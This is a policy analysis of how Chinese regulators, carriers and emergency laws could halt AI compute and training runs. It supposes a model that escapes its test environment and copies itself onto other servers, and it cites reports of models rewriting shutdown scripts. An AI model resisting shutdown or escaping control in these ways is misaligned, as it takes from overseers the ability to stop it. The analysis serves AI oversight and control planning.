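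Gong and Luo explain that a colocation landlord needs an IDC licence if it rents out racks, servers or bandwidth, but not if it only lets a building with power, cooling, fire protection and security, which is property business. If an AI developer leases an empty hall with a power supply, installs its own racks and chips, and trains its own models there, neither the developer nor the landlord needs an IDC licence. The only licensed company involved may be the carrier that supplies the fibre. If the landlord provided the racks, MIIT could act against the landlord, and the landlord could cut power to the racks. The tenant would still own the machines and could move them to another site.

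The licensing rules are least clear for the sale of access to AI models. Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and all three state carriers now sell token packages too. At least three categories in the 2015 catalogue might apply. A token service resembles a cloud application running on shared equipment (B11), but it also processes data online for customers (B21) and supplies them with information (B25). If none of these fits, the service may count as a new type of telecommunications business. The regulations require a company trying out such a service to file a notice with its provincial communications administration. Bird & Bird described this filing as the only lawful way to run a business that the catalogue does not name.

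The licence category matters less for enforcing a halt than who controls the chips. If a token seller rents computing from a licensed cloud provider, the government can cut off its access by issuing an order to the provider. If the seller owns its machines, a ban on selling tokens would cut off its customers and income, but it could still use the chips to train its next model.

### Revising the catalogue

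MIIT may close some of these gaps by revising the catalogue, but its 2026–2030 plan commits it only to "study revising" the text and gives no date or proposed additions. The same part of the plan promises rules for commercial trials of new telecommunications services, clearer licensing standards, and a management system for "intelligent information services" and for networks that connect AI agents. Another passage calls for rules on who is responsible for operating safety when data centers share computing power.

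The ministry also wants to supervise licence holders more closely. It plans to give provincial communications administrations access to a central data platform for the most important telecommunications services, keep a digital file on each company, and use software to flag likely violations. Officials can penalise a company only after a breach, and these measures would let them find breaches sooner.

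Past revisions have taken a long time. The first catalogue dates from 2000, and the authorities revised it in 2001, 2003 and 2015, according to Cai, in *Examining revisions to Catalogue of Telecom Services by Category*. Conventus Law (2016), a legal news service, noted that a draft of the 2015 version was circulating in 2013, and the final text took effect only in March 2016. At that pace, a draft published in 2027 would take effect around 2029 or 2030. MIIT can make small changes faster because the regulations let it adjust individual items itself. Zhong Lun (2023), a Chinese law firm, mentions one such amendment in June 2019.

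A revision could settle which licence a token seller needs and how the rules treat chip rental, and it could give AI computing its own code. The B11 licence now covers both AI clusters and the ordinary servers behind shops, banks and government websites, so suspending a large cloud provider's licence would disrupt far more than AI. With a separate code, MIIT could suspend only the provider's AI business, which would make the threat of suspension more believable.

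The catalogue does not cover captive data centers, because it only sorts telecommunications businesses into types, and a company computing for itself is not running a telecommunications business. To license captive data centers, the State Council would probably have to amend the regulations themselves, or the government would have to rely on another law. MIIT's plan mentions new legislation on building and protecting communications infrastructure, but presents it as a way to keep networks running reliably.

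## Enforcement against unlicensed operators

In January 2017 MIIT set out to enforce the licensing rules across the whole industry. Cloud computing had been a licensed business for less than a year, and the ministry thought the market's growth was disorderly, as Quartz's *China is cracking down on VPNs* reported. Its notice of 17 January opened a 14-month "clean-up" due to end on 31 March 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *China tightens Great Firewall by declaring unauthorised VPN services illegal*. Most of the notice concerns data centers, internet access companies and content-delivery networks, although foreign reporters, judging by both headlines, were most interested in virtual private networks (VPNs), which people in China use to get around internet censorship.

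### The 2017 clean-up

MIIT told its provincial branches and the carriers to look for five practices, according to the English translation in CBL's *China Internet Services Market Regulations*:

- selling data-center, access or content-delivery services with no licence
- selling services, or opening machine rooms, beyond what the licence covers
- lending a licence to an unlicensed company, for example under the name of technical cooperation
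- subletting internet addresses and bandwidth to another company that sells data-center or access services
- building or leasing cross-border lines without approval

The ministry gave no grace period to companies without a licence. It was more patient with data-center companies that were already licensed before the 2015 catalogue and had since moved into cloud or content-delivery services, which now required separate permission.

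| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2017 | The campaign starts, and carriers and operators begin reviewing their customers and contracts |
| 31 March 2017 | Last day for the older licence holders to promise in writing that they will get the new permission |
| 1 April 2017 | Those that made no promise must keep to what their existing licence covers |
| 31 December 2017 | Last day to obtain the new permission |
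| 1 January 2018 | Companies still without it must stop that part of their business |
| 31 March 2018 | Planned end of the campaign |
| 10 May 2018 | MIIT extends the campaign to 31 March 2019 |

The campaign was planned for 14 months but lasted more than two years. MIIT extended it because the ministry was still finding illegal transmission services and unlicensed cross-border connections, according to *MIIT Continuing with Internet "Cleanup"*, a notice from USITO, an American technology trade group.

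The ministry also used the campaign to apply newer requirements to older licences. Since December 2012, new data centers had needed the technical evaluation and the link to the regulator's management systems, but many licences predated those requirements. MIIT gave the holders of those licences until the end of 2017 to comply.

The part of the campaign most relevant to halting a training run is its treatment of licensed operators that failed to meet the requirements. The standard sanction barred them from taking new customers, but the licensing authority would order them to keep serving existing ones, so their machines kept running. This makes sense when the problem is paperwork and the customers are shops and banks, but an official trying to stop a training run would need to order the operator to stop serving an existing customer.

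### How a carrier closes a reseller

The strongest part of the notice required carriers to check who was leasing their network resources and why, and to refuse addresses and bandwidth to anyone using them to run an unlicensed data-center, internet-access or content-delivery business. China Justice Observer's database of Chinese law lists the notice as still valid (*Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market*, 2017), and the licensing measures contain a similar ban, so the duty continued after the campaign.

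Suppose a company in Hebei rents out 2,000 AI chips without a licence. It leases a line and a block of internet addresses from China Unicom.

1. China Unicom compares its customers with the licence records, which MIIT publishes on an online platform, and finds that the company is missing.
2. It disables the line at its own end, or stops directing traffic to those addresses.
3. The company's customers can no longer log in, send data or collect results, and they stop paying.
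4. The company looks for another supplier. China Telecom and China Mobile have the same duty to refuse, and licensed data centers may not sublet their own connections to it.

Nobody has visited the building, and MIIT has not had to ask a court to enforce a penalty. The ministry needs cooperation only from the carriers, which depend on it for their own licences.

The ban on subletting makes this enforcement effective. If the Hebei company had leased its bandwidth from a second reseller, which had leased it from a third, China Unicom would know only the third. It could cut off that reseller, along with all its lawful customers, or pass a request down the chain with no assurance that anyone would act on it. Under the ban, every seller of data-center services should be a direct customer of a carrier or another supplier that the regulator can identify. But the ban covers addresses and bandwidth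 and does not mention computing time, so a broker who resells hours on someone else's chips and leaves the network connection in the owner's name may not be violating it.

Carriers also had to keep records of all customers leasing dedicated international lines and tell those customers that the lines were for internal use only. The records could help officials identify Chinese companies that have private links to machines abroad.

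For AI compute, the carriers' refusal has two weaknesses. It disconnects the site but leaves the chips running, so the Hebei company could use them to train its own model. It also applies only to customers that sell a service requiring a licence. The notice doesn't forbid an AI developer from leasing a line for its captive data center, so a carrier following the notice would have no reason to refuse.

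### What the campaign achieved

MIIT planned to collect quarterly reports from its provincial branches and the carriers, and to publish progress regularly. Its telecom service bulletins give some idea of how much formal enforcement took place around the deadline. The ministry and its branches took action against telecom companies 51 times in the last quarter of 2017, according to MIIT's *工业和信息化部关于电信服务质量的通告（2018年第1号）* (2018). In the first quarter of 2018, when the ban on unlicensed cloud businesses took effect, they took action 27 times, according to *工业和信息化部关于电信服务质量的通告（2018年第2号）* (2018).

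These totals cover telecom breaches of all kinds, including violations of customers' rights, and neither bulletin counts clean-up cases separately. If the totals are complete, the campaign led to at most 78 formal cases nationwide in the six months around its main deadline, which is very few for an industry with many small resellers. Most companies may have obtained licences or left the business before anyone had to punish them. The totals would also leave out carriers' refusals to renew resellers' contracts, which the campaign relied on but which are not penalties.

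Carriers do not seem to have been thorough. A year into the campaign, MIIT was still telling them in the first-quarter bulletin to screen customers through contract terms and monitoring of use, and not to supply illegal operators. One of the original threats had also weakened, since companies that missed the deadline for connecting their security systems were supposed to fail the 2017 licence inspection, but late that year MIIT replaced the annual inspection with an annual report that companies file themselves.

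A smaller exercise in the same bulletin had better results. MIIT rechecked 21 telecom services in which it had found faults during 2017. Seventeen had closed, and the other four had corrected the problem. MIIT had found these faults through test calls and billing checks, not in data centers, and the operators had had months to respond.

### Later campaigns

Provincial regulators have run similar campaigns. From October 2020 to June 2021, Shaanxi's communications administration (陕西省通信管理局) and other departments investigated the sale of broadband in office buildings in four stages. Companies first had to examine and correct their own conduct. Inspectors also checked whether carriers had connected new buildings whose wiring had failed its final inspection, so this campaign also used carriers to police the buildings.

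In a different market, the three carriers banned third parties from selling mobile phone cards online from 1 August 2026. *运营商叫停网售电话卡 通信资费引关注* (2026) reports that two days later, Beijing News (新京报) reporters could still buy cards on several of the largest shopping platforms, and that one shop had hidden its offers on a page for home broadband. By 7 August one of the shops had closed and another had lost its listing. The ban took at least several days to take effect throughout the sales chain, even though all three carriers imposed it at once. A seller of computing would find it harder to keep operating after a ban, because its servers need a working connection every day.

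The CAC runs much larger campaigns under its separate powers over online content and data. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that the CAC's local offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. It also mentions shutdowns. Chinese regulators can evidently contact thousands of companies in a year, and the ratio of about 11 talks to every fine suggests that they usually start with talks.

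### Billing records and online monitoring

MIIT is now trying to detect violations continuously instead of through occasional campaigns. This change had begun by 2019, when the ministry's list of random inspections, *工业和信息化部办公厅关于印发随机抽查事项清单（2019年版）的通知*, let officials skip a site visit if network monitoring or shared data was sufficient. Physical inspections had to follow a plan and avoid public holidays unless there was a real need.

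The 2026–2030 plan goes further under the slogan "governing the network through the network". It calls for a data platform, company files and violation-flagging software that work in real time, and for credit ratings that determine how closely officials watch each company. A separate security project may be as useful for finding unlicensed operators. MIIT wants to check the registered holders of network resources against the resources in use and the access logs. This should reveal cases such as an address registered to a small trading company where thousands of customers are logging in to servers.

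The newest addition concerns bills. On 4 December 2026 MIIT published a notice on billing for data-center services, which it had signed on 24 September. The notice covers cloud, computing and token services, and its stated purpose is consumer protection. Operators must measure accurately what they charge for, including:

- the running time of rented cloud servers
- card-hours for AI computing (one card-hour is one accelerator card used for one hour)
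- the number of tokens in calls to a large AI model
- the time that a customer occupies nodes of a supercomputer

Customers must receive itemised bills and usage warnings. Provincial communications administrations are to monitor billing through online platforms, technical sampling or reports from the companies. MIIT had already started token-billing pilots in Beijing, Zhejiang, Anhui and Guizhou in August, according to its explanation of the notice.

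The catalogue leaves open which licence a company needs to sell tokens. In its billing notice, the ministry treats token counts as a billing item within data-center business, which suggests that a company selling tokens from its own computing service needs an IDC licence. But a billing notice cannot amend the catalogue, and a token seller that rents all its computing from someone else could still argue that it belongs in another category.

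Accurate meters would help show whether operators were complying with a halt. A cluster of 10,000 chips in constant use generates 240,000 card-hours a day, and that number should fall to zero if the operator obeyed an order to idle it. The same records identify the customers using the most compute, who are most likely to be training large models. But the notice does not require operators to send each customer's usage to the regulator, and the monitoring it describes is meant to catch wrong or disputed bills. Many large customers also rent chips for a fixed period and pay the same whether or not they use them, so their bills might not change when the chips stopped, and captive data centers have no outside customers to bill.

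The sanctions are mild. Officials can summon a company for talks, name it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline, and in serious cases they can add it to the ministry's lists of untrustworthy operators. The notice does not let regulators disconnect an operator for inaccurate billing. An official quoted by Xinhua said the ministry would act against companies that evade supervision or bill falsely.

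### Speed

The clean-up was slow mainly because MIIT wanted it to be. The ministry wanted to bring useful companies into the licensing system without disrupting their customers, and it had to find the violators first. Neither problem would arise if Beijing ordered a carrier to disconnect one named cluster. The carrier already knows which line serves the site, and disabling it is routine and could take minutes once the right engineer has the instruction.

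Disconnecting hundreds of sites would take longer, because someone has to match each cluster to its lines, and large data centers often buy connections from more than one carrier. The monitoring now under construction should make that work faster, but it would not shorten the time needed to decide on an order.

The 2017 campaign therefore shows that MIIT can reach almost any company that sells computing over a Chinese network, including small ones it has never visited. It does not show whether the ministry can stop machines within hours, because the ministry never tried. A data-center company that promised in March 2017 to license its cloud business could lawfully keep selling it until the end of December. That would have been enough time for five consecutive eight-week training runs if the company had filed for its licence on the last day or not at all.

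## Emergency powers over networks and AI systems

Licensing rules are a slow way to halt compute, partly because officials must first find a breach. China's emergency laws let the government respond to a danger, such as an accident, a riot or a war, even if every operator has complied with its licence. Their drafters had floods, epidemics and unrest in mind, so it matters whether each law allows an order to stop computing or only lets the state cut communications or take over equipment.

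| Law | Who decides | Trigger | Main measures | Covers an order to stop computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | State Council | A threat to national security or public order | Temporary limits on communications in named regions | Doubtful |
| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 57 and 58 | Government departments, provincial or higher under Article 58 | A security incident or a significant security risk | The operator must remove the danger | Probably, for the network at fault |
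| Emergency Response Law, Article 73 | The government leading the response | A natural disaster, accident or public-health incident | Bans on using equipment; suspension of business activities | Yes |
| Emergency Response Law, Article 74 | The government handling the incident | A public-order incident, such as a riot | Control of equipment, buildings and electricity in an area | Yes, in that area |
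| National Security Law | The bodies handling the crisis | A declared emergency, war or mobilization | Special limits on rights, as other laws provide | Only through another law |
| National Defense Mobilization Law | The national legislature's Standing Committee | A threat to the country's sovereignty or security | Requisition; state control of whole sectors | Indirectly, by taking over the site |
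| Telecommunications Regulations | MIIT, with the State Council's approval | A major natural disaster or similar emergency | Use of telecom facilities to keep communications running | No |

### Cutting off a region

Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law permits "temporary measures such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions if the State Council decides on or approves them (translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET). Older guides call this power Article 58, which now covers summoning operators for talks. The numbering changed on 1 January 2026, when amendments that added an article on AI and raised fines took effect, according to the Library of Congress's *Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026).

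The power to restrict network traffic in a region is better suited to controlling a riot than to shutting down a data center, where a training run would continue despite the restriction. The State Council could presumably name a small region, perhaps one county in Inner Mongolia, but other users there would also lose service unless the order singled out the lines to the data centers. The words "such as" in the provision leave room for other measures. A government lawyer might argue that these include idling the servers, although the natural reading is that they are limited to similar measures aimed at traffic.

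### The Xinjiang shutdown

The authorities had cut off internet access to a whole region years before the Cybersecurity Law existed. On 5 July 2009, a protest in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, over the killing of Uyghur workers at a factory in Guangdong turned into rioting between Uyghurs and Han Chinese that killed 197 people, according to the government. Within about a day, the government had cut internet access across Xinjiang, which had more than 20 million people. It also blocked text messages and international calls. Officials said they wanted to stop the violence from spreading.

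The shutdown lasted just over ten months. Domestic phone calls mostly still worked, and people could open websites hosted inside Xinjiang, including those of local government offices and banks. The authorities restored services in stages, starting with the Xinhua and People's Daily websites in late December 2009. They allowed text messages and international calls again in January and reopened general internet access on 14 May 2010.

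The central government could evidently disconnect a very large area quickly, choose which services to restore, and accept the economic damage for most of a year. State ownership of all the main carriers made this easier. But servers inside Xinjiang kept running and serving local users, so an AI cluster in Urumqi could have kept training models throughout the shutdown. A similar shutdown in Inner Mongolia today would also do far more economic damage to the rest of the country, because cloud customers in Beijing and elsewhere depend on machines there.

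### Orders to the operator of a network

Two lesser-known articles of the Cybersecurity Law are a better fit for a halt order because they apply to operators rather than regions. Under Article 57, when a cybersecurity incident occurs, the authorities must require operators to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and contain the harm. Under Article 58, even before an incident, a provincial or higher department that finds a fairly large security risk in a network can summon the head of the company, who must then do what the department requires.

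Both articles apply to captive data centers, which the licensing rules do not cover. The law defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that stores, transmits or processes information, and a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one. A company that trains models only for its own use fits the definition of a network operator.

The articles apply most clearly when an AI system is already causing trouble on a network. If a model broke into another company's servers, a department could reasonably decide that stopping the cluster was a necessary measure. The articles are harder to apply to a training run that has not affected anything outside its building, because officials would have to argue that the network itself is a security risk because of what the finished model might do.

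The fines are also small for a large AI company. An operator that neglects its basic duty to protect its network and then refuses to correct the problem can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 10 million yuan only if the consequences are exceptionally severe. At $2 per chip per hour, an operator renting out 10,000 chips earns 500,000 yuan in three and a half hours and 10 million yuan in about three days.

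### The Emergency Response Law

The clearest legal basis for a halt is the Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024. After a natural disaster, accident or public-health incident, Article 73 lets the government leading the response ban or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, close sites, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. AI chips are equipment, and renting them out or training a commercial model on them is a business activity. The article does not distinguish between public clouds and captive data centers.

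Article 74 lets the government control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply within a specific area during a public-order incident, so officials could cut the power if an operator refused to idle its machines.

Suppose a model being tested in Inner Mongolia escapes its test environment and copies itself onto other companies' servers. If the government treats this as an accident, the law allows the following steps:

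1. The local government starts an emergency response, reports to the next level up and announces the measures it will take and how long it expects them to last.
2. Its emergency command orders the operator to stop using the cluster. Under the *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), an order from the command has the same force as one from the government that set it up.
3. Officials require cloud providers to hand over the information needed for the response, such as a list of machines that the model has reached.
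4. If copies have spread to Guizhou, responsibility passes to a higher level. The State Council, under the premier, directs the response to the most serious emergencies.
5. Once the danger is under control, the government must end the emergency measures.

None of these steps requires a licence breach or MIIT's approval, and the law tells governments to act immediately.

The main uncertainty is what would trigger these powers. The law recognises four kinds of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public-health incidents and public-order incidents. An AI system that escapes control would fit best as an accident, while a terrorist attack planned with AI would be a public-order incident. The law's definition covers sudden events that may cause serious harm, so officials would not have to wait for deaths. But a training run that is going as its engineers intended is hard to describe as a sudden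 event, even if the government has good reason to fear the result.

The preventive powers are weaker. When a serious disaster or accident looks likely, local governments can issue a warning and close places that are vulnerable to it. They could close a beach before a typhoon, but this power may not cover a data center that is the source of the danger. Local governments must also register sites that could easily cause an accident and order their owners to take precautions. A province could try to register the largest AI clusters as such sites, and the precautions it orders might include a way to stop them quickly.

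The law also lets governments requisition equipment and premises for urgent emergency needs, provided they return them afterwards and pay fair compensation for damage or loss. A government that only wanted a cluster switched off would not need to requisition it, since Article 73 already allows a ban on using it.

An order must be proportionate to the danger, and where several measures would work, officials should choose the one that least harms people's rights. Stopping one company's cluster would be easier to justify than closing every AI data center in a province, though this leaves open how far a court would enforce the limit. If a company disobeys, officials first order it to comply. It faces administrative penalties if the consequences are serious, and can face police penalties or prosecution if its refusal amounts to a public-security offence or a crime.

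If ordinary emergency measures fail, either the State Council or the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, can declare a state of emergency. The Standing Committee can then authorise measures that no existing law provides for.

### National security and war

The National Security Law of 2015 adds little legal basis for a halt order. Once the state has declared an emergency, war or mobilisation, the bodies managing the crisis may limit the rights of citizens and organisations, but only as other laws or the NPC Standing Committee provide. The law also requires organisations to assist the security services. An official could cite that duty to support a request to a cloud provider, but the duty does not create a procedure for closing one.

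The NPC Standing Committee adopted a revised National Defense Mobilization Law of 82 articles on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Under the previous law, the Standing Committee decided on a general or partial mobilization and the president put it into effect, according to the Library of Congress's *Defense Mobilization Law Approved* (2010).

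The revision seems to have widened the grounds for mobilization. In *Beijing is preparing a legal framework for mobilizing resources*, Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service interprets it as covering threats to China's "unity, security, and development interests" and expects the state to be able to draw on energy, telecommunications and information infrastructure. A draft required the authorities to manage all communications platforms during a mobilization and added wireless communications to the sectors under wartime control, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*. The revised law limits special measures to those that are necessary, reasonable and timely, as the data company Datenna (2026) noted.

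A separate statute, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), allows the state to requisition equipment, facilities and premises for mobilization, with compensation for direct economic losses. If the government took over a data center, it could stop customers' jobs. But these laws exist to put civilian resources to military use, and in a war Beijing would probably want the chips running for the armed forces. Mobilization could therefore end a private company's training run without reducing the amount of compute in use.

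### Fitting AI into the emergency system

In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The plan helps officials argue that an AI incident can be an emergency, but it cannot add a new category to the four types of emergency in the law.

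In a paper that first appeared in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues try to fit AI emergencies into the system China already uses for other disasters. That system has four phases, in which officials first try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, then watch for warning signs, then contain the harm and rescue people, and finally rebuild. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted the same phases in its September 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

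The paper's main proposal is that developers adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and commits to what it will do if a model has them. Chinese developers already have to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make approval depend on having a safety policy and passing tests for catastrophic risks.

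One proposal for the response phase is for developers to cut off access to a dangerous model and for compute providers to suspend or restrict the hardware it needs to spread. Providers could also monitor their clusters for signs that a model is copying itself. A cloud company could restrict hardware and monitor clusters with the software it already uses to manage customers' jobs.

The paper's proposals do not give a named authority the legal power to order a compute provider to stop in a crisis, or set a deadline for obeying. As the paper acknowledges, safety policies mainly serve the first two phases, and they work only if the tests are good and companies keep their promises. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so, although several Western signatories had also failed to. Requiring a safety policy for approval of public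 services would also do little about a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

Existing AI regulation also focuses mainly on services offered to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed their filings, according to CAICT's review of internet law in 2025. In the first phase of a campaign that began that April, the CAC and its local offices also took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. However, officials can remove an app without taking action against the computing cluster it runs on.

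Regulators can also restrict use of an AI system without declaring an emergency. In early 2026, after many Chinese companies and local governments started using the AI agent OpenClaw, central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies. China's cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. OpenClaw is open-source software that anyone can download, so the authorities acted through the organisations using it.

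### Guidance on loss of control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, prepared under the CAC's guidance and published in September 2026, treats loss of control as a present concern. It cites industry reports of models that disabled or rewrote a shutdown script to continue a task, and of models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. It warns that such behaviour makes it harder for people to interrupt an AI system. This is a good reason to have a way to stop the machines without relying on the model's own software.

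One of the framework's principles is timely action against risks to national security and human survival. The framework also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It lists the interruption of computing tasks as a risk to computing facilities, along with stolen models and hijacked training runs.

The framework is not binding. Officials could cite it to explain why a model was dangerous, but they would need statutory authority to stop the model. The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI promises state support for AI and stronger risk monitoring and oversight, but it does not grant that authority.

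### The planned AI law

A national AI law could fill the gap, and official language about the danger has become much stronger. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had called in September for an AI security supervision platform and faster progress on AI laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Most of the dangers he listed were more familiar, such as political rumours, cyberattacks and foreign espionage. It is also unclear whether Beijing would accept the consequences of halting its own AI industry.

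China still had no national AI law when Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, described the government's plans on 3 November 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive law and on separate legislation covering data, compute and algorithms, but Wang gave no date for a draft.

The verb in Wang's statement about compute, 保障, means to safeguard or guarantee, which suggests that the legislation will at least partly aim to secure the supply of computing power. The news site Ifeng reported that Wang also promised transition periods to make compliance easier and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under looser rules. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. Those disclosures could give officials earlier warning of a dangerous system. However, officials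 would need a law that let them act on the risk alone to stop a training run before anything had gone wrong, and Wang did not mention such a power.

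## State ownership and Party control of operators

Under the licensing rules and the emergency laws, officials must point to a breach, an incident or an imminent danger before they can act, but an owner doesn't have to. If China Telecom decided to stop renting out its own chips in Guizhou, it could end the jobs running on them, and customers would have no published decision to challenge. They could sue for breach of contract or complain that the company had suspended their service without a proper reason, but the chips would be idle in the meantime.

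The Chinese state owns all three big carriers, so it can give them instructions as their owner. But those instructions apply only to what the carriers control, and the carriers own a smaller share of China's AI compute than their size suggests.

### From Beijing to the machine room

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds the central government's shares in the carriers' parent groups and grades the companies' performance. The Communist Party's central personnel office, the Organization Department, selects each group's chairman, president and Party secretary. The chairman is normally also the Party secretary.

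The Party moves these executives between the three competitors and the government. Chen Zhongyue, China Mobile's chairman as of August 2026, previously chaired China Unicom. Liu Liehong, who chaired China Unicom before him, left in 2023 to become the first head of the NDA. Because their next jobs depend on the Party, these executives have a strong reason to carry out its instructions.

Suppose the leadership wants a cluster of 10,000 chips that China Telecom owns in Guizhou to go idle. The instruction could travel like this:

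1. A senior leader, or SASAC on the leadership's behalf, contacts Ke Ruiwen, who is China Telecom's chairman, chief executive and Party secretary.
2. The company's Party committee discusses the matter. Party rules from the end of 2019 require such committees in state companies to consider major business decisions before the board or the managers take them. In an emergency this could be a short telephone call.
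3. The executives instruct the cloud subsidiary, which runs the software, and the Guizhou provincial company, which looks after the buildings.
4. The cloud subsidiary's engineers end the jobs. If they can't, the provincial company tells the data-center manager to switch off the racks.

Provincial companies are themselves substantial operators. China Telecom's subsidiary in Xinjiang runs at least four data centers, according to C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates security threats.

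Outside shareholders rarely have a say in the operators' subsidiaries. China Mobile's half-year report shows that the group fully owns its specialist subsidiaries. China Telecom may become a partial exception because it plans to bring strategic investors into its AI subsidiary.

The carriers are also centralising control of their machines, which could let headquarters skip the last steps. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) describes a new Office of Computing Power for centralised scheduling, and management software that now runs at national, hub and regional level. China Unicom (2026) has a platform that allocates computing power across its entire network and has cut the number of headquarters management departments by nearly 40 percent. The companies are doing this to sell more computing at lower cost, but an engineer who can place a job on a distant cluster can usually stop it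 too.

### What the carriers own, host and connect

The three companies measure their computing capacity differently, so the figures below, for the first half of 2026, cannot be added together.

| Carrier | AI compute | Data centers | Revenue from cloud and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 70.8 EFLOPS of its own, plus about 48 belonging to others but connected to its platform | Nearly 8 gigawatts of power capacity | 61.8 billion yuan (cloud) |
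| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS, including machines it rents | 19.0 billion yuan in revenue, part of the 52.9 billion | 52.9 billion yuan (cloud and data centers) |
| China Unicom | Clusters of 10,000 chips, with no total announced | 1.15 million standard cabinets, or about 2.9 gigawatts | 41.9 billion yuan (cloud, data centers and digital applications) |

At the end of June, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute. China Telecom owned about 3 percent of it, and China Mobile owned or rented about 5 percent. Even if China Unicom had as much as China Telecom, the three would hold less than an eighth of the total. The telecom industry had 94.4 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's telecom industry stalls as traditional revenue dries up* (2026), or 6 percent of the national total at the time.

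The carriers' AI chips are heavily used, so idling them would stop real work. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) lists four clusters of 10,000 graphics processors each, large enough for serious training runs, and puts the utilisation of its AI compute at 94 percent. China Mobile reports more than 90 percent.

China Telecom also connects 48 EFLOPS of computing capacity that it doesn't own. Its Xirang platform, like other scheduling platforms, could stop sending jobs to those machines but could not make their owners idle them.

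The carriers have a much larger share of the data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis, maps more than 1,000 facilities and puts China's data-center capacity at over 24 gigawatts. By that estimate, China Telecom alone would have about a third. The comparison is rough because companies may count all the power supplied to a site or only the power available to its computers. SemiAnalysis also notes that published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15.

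State-owned carriers hold a third of the data-center power but only 3 percent of the AI compute. China Telecom's own AI chips probably draw a few hundred megawatts at most. Much of the remaining power supplies ordinary servers, telephone equipment, or machines that belong to tenants. The largest cloud company in the SemiAnalysis study rents a fifth of national capacity, and a carrier that rents space to such a company can switch off its racks. The state therefore has some control over many chips it does not own, though its powers as a landlord are blunter than those it has over its own chips.

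MIIT's rack count is less helpful. The three carriers had 938,000 racks serving outside customers at the end of 2025, up 108,000 in a year, according to MIIT's *2025年我国电信业务总量同比增长9.1%* (2026). China Unicom alone reports more cabinets than that because it converts its capacity into standard units of 2.5 kilowatts, so a single AI cabinet can count as 40.

### Cloud revenue and networks

The carriers look strong in general cloud services and weak in AI. GMT8 Press reports that China Telecom ranked second in rented cloud infrastructure in 2025. China Mobile says the research firm IDC placed it among the top three public clouds for the first time in the second half of that year. Omdia, a research firm that measures the market differently, ranked Huawei second in the last quarter of 2025, with a 17 percent share, according to Business Wire.

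The ranking is different for AI, where Alibaba had 42 percent of the market for "full-stack AI cloud" services in the first half of 2026, followed by ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime, according to figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan in 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). No state carrier was in the top five. The whole market was worth 58.1 billion yuan, less than China Telecom's cloud revenue in the same six months, so most of what the company reports as cloud revenue must come from other services. China Mobile earned only 5.3 billion yuan from AI computing services.

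The carriers have few rivals in networks. They had 691 million fixed broadband lines at the end of 2025. They also own most of the long-distance fibre between cities, including the high-capacity links that planners want between the computing hubs. More than 70 transmission channels connected the hubs and other key regions by the end of June 2026, according to *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026).

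International traffic must pass through MIIT-approved gateways that the carriers run. China Mobile alone had 437 terabits per second of international transmission capacity in mid-2026, although this includes routes outside China. The state can therefore use the carriers to isolate nearly any commercial data center from its users and to cut Chinese developers off from machines they rent abroad, though the chips would keep running in both cases.

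### Influence over private operators

Most of China's AI compute belongs to companies that the central government doesn't own, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The state has four kinds of influence over such companies, and each gives it different rights.

The best-known type of state stake is the special management share, or "golden share", which is about 1 percent of a company and comes with unusual rights. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered internet news providers to adopt "special management" arrangements, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*.

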